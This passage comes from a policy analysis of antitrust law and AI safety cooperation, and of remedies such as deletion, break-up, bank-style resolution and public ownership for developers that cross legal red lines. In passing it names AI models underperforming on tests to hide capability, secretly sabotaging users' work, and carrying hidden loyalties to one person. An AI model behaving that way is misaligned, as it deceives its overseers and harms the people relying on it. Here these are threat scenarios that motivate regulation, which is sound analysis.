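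Less ambitious cooperation carries less risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists testing each other's models, reporting incidents, pooling computing power and writing common standards. Two companies that exchange a method for detecting dangerous behaviour don't reduce what either sells. Agreeing on a shared safety limit is riskier, because the limit could decide which products reach the market. The "common limit" on capability that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November would raise this problem if developers adopted it by agreement.

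Even so, fear of antitrust law seems to have reduced ordinary cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. A Lawfare analysis cited by the International Center for Law & Economics suggested that antitrust concerns may discourage work on unreleased systems. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Companies also have commercial reasons not to help their rivals, so antitrust law probably isn't the whole explanation.

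The risk became less theoretical in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and asking the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him and said his company would not wait for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

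On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance, and Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

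The consumers still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, rather than just announced similar views. Working together on safety tests is not the same as agreeing to delay products. But even a weak claim can be expensive to fight, because a successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times the damages. If 10 million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The antitrust risk seems low for sharing test methods, uncertain for common safety limits and serious for a binding pause.

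### Proposed exemptions and guidance

The US antitrust agencies could reduce the uncertainty by saying what they consider legal. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Companies can already ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months.

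Official guidance would not bind private plaintiffs like the four consumers. Congress solved a similar problem in cybersecurity with a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats. In July, a bipartisan group of legislators proposed a version for AI, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Just Security article is by supporters of the bill who advised its sponsors on it.

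The bill would allow companies to share information about serious AI security risks, including help with weapons and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. In court, the companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing those risks. The attorney general could ask a judge to stop an agreement that was likely to increase risk overall.

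These conditions would catch a crude cartel, but the bill has gaps. Companies would have to notify the government of a delay but not wait for approval, and the government would have to keep the notice secret. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It explicitly excludes price-fixing and market-sharing from its protection for information exchanges, but not from its protection for agreed delays, although the exclusive-purpose test should exclude most abuses. The exemption would be harder to misuse if notices were made public with dangerous details removed and each agreement had an expiry date.

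In September, senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The idea has opponents in both political camps. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, because four leaders that agree to slow down can save money on research while keeping their positions, and they could set a safety standard that only they can meet.

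Most of the unnamed antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so the poll doesn't measure opinion across the field. One respondent thought a technical standards body could handle safety concerns under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

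A US exemption would not settle the matter abroad. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no equivalent body to grant the waiver Amodei wants.

A government red line would avoid much of this conflict. Felstead calls a statute requiring developers to stop at a specified threshold the "cleanest solution", because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. The government would also decide where to stop, rather than companies that might profit from the decision. Developers would still need legal protection to agree on anything stricter, such as pausing at an earlier warning level.

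## Dealing with monopoly power after a line is crossed

A developer that crosses a red line may keep the customers it won even after it withdraws the product. The government's response should depend on how the developer got its power. If the developer won the market through a banned deployment, the aim is to take away that gain. If it was already dominant, the aim is to stop its model without shutting down the hospitals and banks that rely on it. If the government wants to ban the concentration of power itself, somebody has to define how much power is too much.

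### When a banned deployment wins the market

Fines can fall far short of what a firm gains by crossing a red line. Suppose a firm with annual turnover of $50 billion stands to gain $8 billion from a deployment it knows is illegal. A fine of 7% of turnover, the EU's maximum for banned practices, is $3.5 billion, so the firm would still profit even if regulators were certain to catch it. If they have only a 50% chance of catching it, the expected fine is $1.75 billion and the firm gains $6.25 billion on average. To deter the firm by itself, a fine would have to be at least $16 billion (8 ÷ 0.5). That is 32% of turnover, more than four times the EU's maximum.

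Competition law may not cover a monopoly gained by crossing a red line. In the US, Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals instead of offering a better product, but it doesn't ban having one. A model released without the required safeguards may be better at what customers want, so a court could find that the developer broke the safety law but not competition law. A red-line statute therefore needs its own remedies for market power.

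### Taking the profits

One such remedy is to make the firm hand over what it earned from the violation, on top of any fine, as US courts do with insider traders. In the example above, a firm that regulators caught would lose the $8 billion and pay $3.5 billion more. But with a 50% chance of detection, its expected loss is $5.75 billion, still less than the gain. The violation becomes unprofitable only when the chance of detection passes about 70% (8 ÷ 11.5). Regulators can probably detect violations that often for a public chatbot, but not for a model that the developer uses only internally.

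The gain is also hard to measure. A developer may lose money on a banned model while signing up customers who will pay for years. If $2 billion of the $8 billion is profit from the deployment and the rest is the future value of those customers, a court that takes only the profit leaves the firm with $6 billion.

US enforcers proposed a broader measure in their case over Google's advertising technology. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes an escrow account funded with half of Google's revenue from two products that it had unlawfully tied together. Part of the money would have covered publishers' costs. Revenue is easier to measure than profit, and helping customers to switch weakens the firm's hold on them. But neither version takes a dangerous model off the market, so a regulator would still need an order to stop the deployment.

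### Deleting the model

The FTC has ordered firms to destroy algorithms since 2019, when it acted against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a commissioner, reasoned that companies should not profit from illegally collected data "or any algorithm developed using it" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). EPIC's *U.S. Regulators Order Algorithm and Data Deletion in Settlement with Weight Watchers* (2022) describes similar orders against the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and Weight Watchers in 2022.

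Those cases were about how firms had obtained their data. The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to what a red-line regulator would need, because it included deletion over an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. The agency may since have become more reluctant to require deletion. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, said such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

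Deletion is a better remedy than most for a dangerous model because it removes both the danger and the commercial advantage. It fails if other people have copies, or if the developer has already used the model to build its successor. An order can cover everything "derived" from the banned model, but if that model wrote half the code for every later one, the developer might have to delete its whole product line. Investigators also can't study a deleted model, so the regulator would probably have to keep one copy and protect it from theft.

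### Forced access and the Google search ruling

A court can also make a monopolist share the assets that keep rivals out. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required AT&T, then the US telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents, mostly for free. The most relevant modern precedent is the case over Google's search engine.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. It had paid Apple, Samsung and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their devices. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out his remedies. For six years, Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its AI assistants. It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how users interact with results, and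 provide them with search results and ads while they build their own systems. It may still pay to be the default, as long as the deal isn't exclusive.

Generative AI was not part of the original case, and Google argued that the remedies should not cover it. Mehta included it because chatbots and search engines both answer a broad range of questions, which makes chatbots a threat to Google's monopoly. An Apple executive had testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI. Mehta also relied on a decision in the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, in which the court extended remedies to newer technologies that might weaken Microsoft's monopoly. He did not want Google to repeat with its Gemini app what it had done with search, so he rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could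 qualify for Google's data.

*Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* (Brennan, 2025) notes that the Justice Department initially asked that Google give up its interests in rival AI companies. Judge Mehta refused even to require Google to report its investments.

The government had proposed that the AI provisions cover any product that uses generative AI. In its second opinion on the remedies, the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia limited them to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. A specialised model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the provisions, however much market power it brought.

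AI also seems to have made the remedies milder. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, points out that Mehta refused to ban payments for default placement partly because competition from AI made Google's position look less secure. Judge Leonie Brinkema also gave AI some weight when she decided the advertising case in September 2026. A developer that had crossed a red line could make the same argument convincingly, because new models come out every few months.

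The case has also been slow. The government sued in October 2020, both sides have appealed, and they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, more than six years after the suit began (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). An AI developer with a six-month lead could have replaced its models many times by then. State enforcers say that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Federal enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026).

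### Why sharing a dangerous model spreads the danger

Forced access to search data works because rivals can use the data to compete but can't do much physical harm with it. If a monopoly depends on a model that helps people make pathogens, forcing the company to share the model would end the monopoly but increase the danger.

If each company that holds the model has a 2% chance each year of having it stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 2% with one holder, about 10% with five (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 18% with ten. The new holders would also compete for customers, which would give each a reason to loosen its safeguards.

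The Google judgment screens competitors. To qualify, a company must meet data security standards, agree to regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to compete. The court added a yearly recertification because an audit might begin only after "the mischief has likely already occurred". A regulator could copy these conditions, and they would make theft less likely. But if releasing the model is illegal, every screened company that releases it will still break the law.

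It seems better to share what helped the developer win but isn't dangerous in itself. For example, customers could take their data and settings to another supplier, and rivals could take over some of the developer's contracts for computing power. The developer could also license a version of the model that has passed the regulator's tests. If rivals used that version only through the developer's servers, the parameters would stay in one place, but the rivals would depend on the company they were supposed to compete with.

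### Breaking up a developer

A break-up forces a firm to sell part of itself. The best-known American example is AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Courts have been much less willing to break up today's technology companies. The US government has won none of its three attempts, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

In the search case, the government wanted Google to sell Chrome, which accounts for about 20% of US searches. Judge Mehta rejected the sale. He held that ordering a sale requires clearer evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly than restricting conduct does. Google had also won users lawfully with a better search engine, and he could not find that enough of its dominance came from the illegal contracts. He also saw practical problems with a sale, because Chrome depends on Google's infrastructure, more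 than 80% of its users are outside the US, and the government's own expert expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

Brinkema likewise refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange or the tool publishers use to manage ad space. Montoya reports that the judge thought a sale would be too complex and criticised the government for not having a committed buyer. Google had warned that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second and "absolutely has to keep working", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

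Vaheesan objects that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy and has said that hardship to the defendant is no reason to deny it. This is a fair criticism of how much weight the judges gave to disruption, but it doesn't answer Mehta's point about causation. That point would be just as troublesome after a red-line violation, because a developer could say that customers came for its prices or good software and not for the banned capability. A legislature could address this by presuming that market share gained during a violation came from the violation, unless the firm proves otherwise.

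Breaking up an AI developer raises a problem that breaking up AT&T did not. Engineers can divide a telephone network by region, but they can't divide a model. If both successor companies get a copy, two developers have the dangerous model, each with perhaps half the safety staff. If only one gets it, that company keeps the monopoly.

Separating different kinds of business is more practical. Sitaraman proposes keeping the layers of the AI industry under separate ownership so that, for example, a cloud company could not also sell its own models. This would not create extra copies of a dangerous model, but it also would not address a firm's monopoly in models.

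### Utility regulation

Governments often let one company supply electricity or water and then control its prices and the quality of its service. Sitaraman would apply some tools of utility regulation to AI, including equal access for all customers and rules that make it easier to switch suppliers.

Goldstein and Salib think regulating price and quality would be a disaster for AI. The government would have to decide what a good product looks like, or ask companies to bid to meet its specifications. But even leading experts disagree about where the technology is heading, and Goldstein and Salib argue that the only way to find out is to let many companies make big bets, most of which will fail. Their argument is strong for an ordinary AI market, but weaker after a developer has crossed a red line, because the government may want slower progress towards the banned capability.

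The incentives are more worrying. Regulators commonly let a utility earn a set return on the capital it invests. At 8%, a developer regulated this way could earn $8 billion a year on $100 billion of data centres and $16 billion on $200 billion. It would have a reason to build more computing power than its customers need. It could use the excess to train more dangerous models, so a regulator would have to limit training as well as prices.

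Equal access can backfire too. A company that has to serve everyone on the same terms can't easily turn away a customer who asks suspicious questions about viruses. The rules would need a safety exception, which the company could then use against a rival.

### Profit-sharing

Another approach is to leave the monopoly in place but redistribute some of its profits. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2020, an AI developer promises in advance to give away part of any profits that reach a substantial share of world output. Companies might agree because the promise costs them almost nothing unless their profits grow that large.

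For example, a clause might take 20% of profits above 1% of world output. World output is about $110 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.1 trillion. A developer with annual profits of $1.5 trillion would give away $80 billion.

A company can drop a promise like this before it matters. In 2019 OpenAI capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. A binding contract or a tax would be harder to escape.

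Profit is also a poor measure of power. Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible 2045 in which four developers have automated about 6% of the world economy. Each has $10 trillion in revenue, but competition holds its profit to about $100 billion. Goldstein and Salib describe such companies as immensely powerful, yet none would owe anything under the imagined clause. And if a dangerous model did produce a windfall, everyone who received a share would have a reason to oppose switching the model off.

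### Stopping a model that others depend on

When a dominant developer crosses a line, the government may hesitate to act because doing so would hurt too many people. A similar concern affected the remedy in the Google search case. Judge Mehta let Google keep paying for default placement, partly because ending the payments could do "crippling" harm to some of the companies that receive them. A developer that expects similar leniency has less reason to obey the law and more reason to make itself hard to replace.

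Banking regulators have the same problem and have developed a procedure for it called resolution, which is meant to keep the service running without rescuing the firm. On Friday 10 March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took control. Depositors could use their money again on Monday morning, while the shareholders lost their investment. Resolution depends on plans made in advance, an outside administrator and an orderly wind-down, all of which a government could copy for AI.

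#### Continuity plans

Large US banks have to write plans for their own failure. Governments could require a similar plan from a dominant AI developer, which would have to keep an older, compliant model ready to run and list the customers who need it most.

Those customers need their own plans. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support their important functions. Legislators could extend this requirement to hospitals and public agencies. The plans also need testing, so legislators could require a hospital to run for a day each year on its backup model or without any model.

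Rivals may not have enough capacity to serve all the displaced users. Suppose the dominant developer handles 60% of all requests, and its rivals handle the other 40% while using 80% of their capacity. At full capacity, the rivals could handle 50% of all requests. The extra 10% would cover only one in six of the displaced requests. But stopping the model also frees the computers that ran it, and the government could use them to run the older model or rent them to rivals.

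#### An outside administrator

The developer's managers are the wrong people to oversee the withdrawal, because they lose money whenever a customer leaves. An outside administrator could take over the servers, access controls and logs, keep paying the engineers and carry out the regulator's order. Once the model was withdrawn, the administrator would hand the company back to its managers or over to its new owners.

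An administrator for an AI developer would be harder to find than one for a bank. The US has thousands of bank examiners, but few people outside the leading developers know how to run a frontier model. The administrator would depend on the developer's engineers, who might resign. The regulator would have to recruit and train a team before it needed one.

Officials may also be afraid to carry out a plan they have prepared. Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse in March 2023 but instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it. The sale kept the bank's services running but left the country with one giant bank instead of two. Selling a failed AI developer to its largest competitor would have a similar effect.

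#### Staged withdrawal

A regulator can cut off access in stages. It could immediately stop new sign-ups and switch off the dangerous function, then remove casual users, then businesses, and let hospitals and emergency services keep access until they have a replacement.

A staged withdrawal is better than an immediate shutdown if the model does little enough harm in the meantime. Suppose the disruption from a sudden shutdown would do 90 units more damage than the disruption from a 30-day withdrawal. The slower route is better if the model does less than 3 units of harm a day on average over those 30 days. If the model would do 20 units a day with open access but only 1 with access limited to vetted hospitals, a staged withdrawal makes sense with that limit in place.

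The comparison with banks does not hold if the danger comes from the model rather than its users. A failed bank does not become more dangerous over a weekend, but a model that has been secretly sabotaging its users' work could do serious harm if left running, especially in hospitals. The regulator should shut such a model down immediately and rely on the continuity plans, which is the main reason to require them beforehand.

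### Concentration of power as a red line

Some people want to prohibit extreme concentrations of power directly, whether or not the firm or government involved has broken another rule. Stead and Hobbs give a three-part definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

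This definition is a useful description of the risk, and Stead and Hobbs intend it as a framework for thinking, not as a statute. It would not work as a legal test, because the third part applies only once no court can reverse the situation. By the time there was a violation, a court could do nothing about it. A workable trigger has to apply earlier, while a court can still act.

#### Triggers based on size

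Shares and sales are the easiest things to measure. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia would already exceed a 50% limit on a company's share of chip sales, although it has not disempowered a majority of people. The three cloud companies might each fall below a 50% limit on computing capacity.

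Revenue is no better as a test. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, each of the four developers has revenue equal to about 1.5% of world output, so a 1% limit would catch all four even though they compete fiercely. It would also miss a developer that sold nothing, as would the revenue tests in the bills before Congress.

A limit on how far a developer's internal models may be ahead of anything available outside would target the danger more directly. For example, it could apply when a developer uses a model more than a year ahead. However, the developer could hide its lead by making its models do badly on tests, and the estimate of a year would be open to dispute.

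These measures are too crude to justify an outright ban, but they could trigger closer supervision. The EU's Digital Markets Act already works this way for large online platforms. A company that passes certain thresholds for size and users takes on extra duties, such as not favouring its own services, even if it has done nothing wrong.

#### Bans on particular acts

A red line works better on something a person does, and the most promising candidate is giving an AI system a secret loyalty. Stead and Hobbs mention AI systems "assigned specific loyalties" as one way somebody could gain power almost instantly. A law could forbid anyone to build or deploy a system that secretly serves one person's interests against those of its lawful operator. No honest business needs such a system, and the ban would apply equally to a chief executive and a president. Inspectors might struggle to find a well-hidden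 loyalty, so the law would also need to protect whistleblowers and give inspectors access to training records.

Another candidate is a ban on armed forces or police made up of AI systems that answer to one person. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. All ten will obey only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If obedient AI systems replace the commanders, the order will be carried out every time. A law could therefore give several human officers, appointed by different people, the power to stop any use of force. Such a law would be easy to write but hard to enforce against the government that commands the army.

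### Public ownership

A government can take over a developer completely, buy a share of it or build a public competitor. All three have had support in 2026.

In June President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) argues that such stakes have civic benefits that critics overlook. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

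By contrast, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety or sharing wealth.

A public stake would give taxpayers some of the profits, but it would also give the government a reason not to enforce its own red lines. If the treasury owns 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, an order that cuts the developer's value by a fifth costs the treasury $20 billion. Non-voting shares held by a fund that has no contact with the regulator would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

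The US has tried full public ownership of a dangerous technology before. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's nuclear materials and reactors, and Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. State control probably slowed the spread of nuclear technology at home. But the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained for years that it neglected safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and made a separate agency responsible for safety regulation.

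#### Moving the monopoly to the state

The most serious worry about nationalisation is that it would move the monopoly to the state, which already has an army, a police force and the power to tax. Stead and Hobbs's definition is not limited to companies. They also call Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department a warning of how these risks will appear. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms only because it was a separate company, whereas the head of a nationalised laboratory who refused would probably be dismissed immediately.

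Supporters of nationalisation can reply that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. This is a good argument where elections are secure and the public can see what the government is doing with its models. It is weaker for secret military and intelligence uses, and weakest in the case people fear most, where a government uses AI to avoid losing power.

Nationalisation addresses private profit and control, but it doesn't reduce concentration. If a government takes over a developer anyway, perhaps because nobody else can run a dangerous model safely, the takeover should have an expiry date. The regulator should be independent of the ministry that runs the laboratory, and the legislature and courts should be able to inspect the model's instructions and records of its use.

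A public competitor carries less risk than a takeover. Sitaraman proposes publicly owned cloud infrastructure so that the government doesn't depend on contracts with a few companies. This would add a supplier instead of replacing the existing ones with the state. It would do little about a private developer that was already far ahead, and the same red lines would have to apply to the public cloud as to everyone else.

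### Which remedy fits which situation

| Situation | Remedy | Existing law | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banned deployment won the market | Fines | EU fines for banned AI practices | Fines large enough to exceed the expected gain |
| A banned deployment won the market | Surrender of profits | US securities cases | Use for AI red lines |
| A banned deployment won the market | Deletion of the model | FTC orders on data and consumer protection | Use for AI red lines |
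| A banned deployment won the market | Access to data and customers, but not to the dangerous model | Data-sharing in the Google search case, under appeal | Use for AI red lines |
| A banned deployment won the market | Break-up | US antitrust law, though courts have refused it for Google | A presumption that the violation caused the gain |
| Others depend on the model | Continuity plans | EU rules for financial firms | Plans for hospitals, public agencies and AI developers |
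| Others depend on the model | Outside administrator and staged withdrawal | Bank resolution | A version for AI developers |
| Others depend on the model | Price and service regulation | Electricity and water | Use for AI |
| Concentration is itself the line | Extra duties above a size threshold | EU rules for large online platforms | Thresholds for leading AI developers |
| Concentration is itself the line | Bans on secret loyalties and on AI forces that answer to one person | General laws on fraud and the armed forces may cover some cases | Specific bans |
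| Concentration is itself the line | Profit-sharing | Ordinary taxes on profits | The Windfall Clause |
| Concentration is itself the line | Public stake or public competitor | Government shareholdings in other industries | The Public Wealth Fund and public cloud infrastructure |
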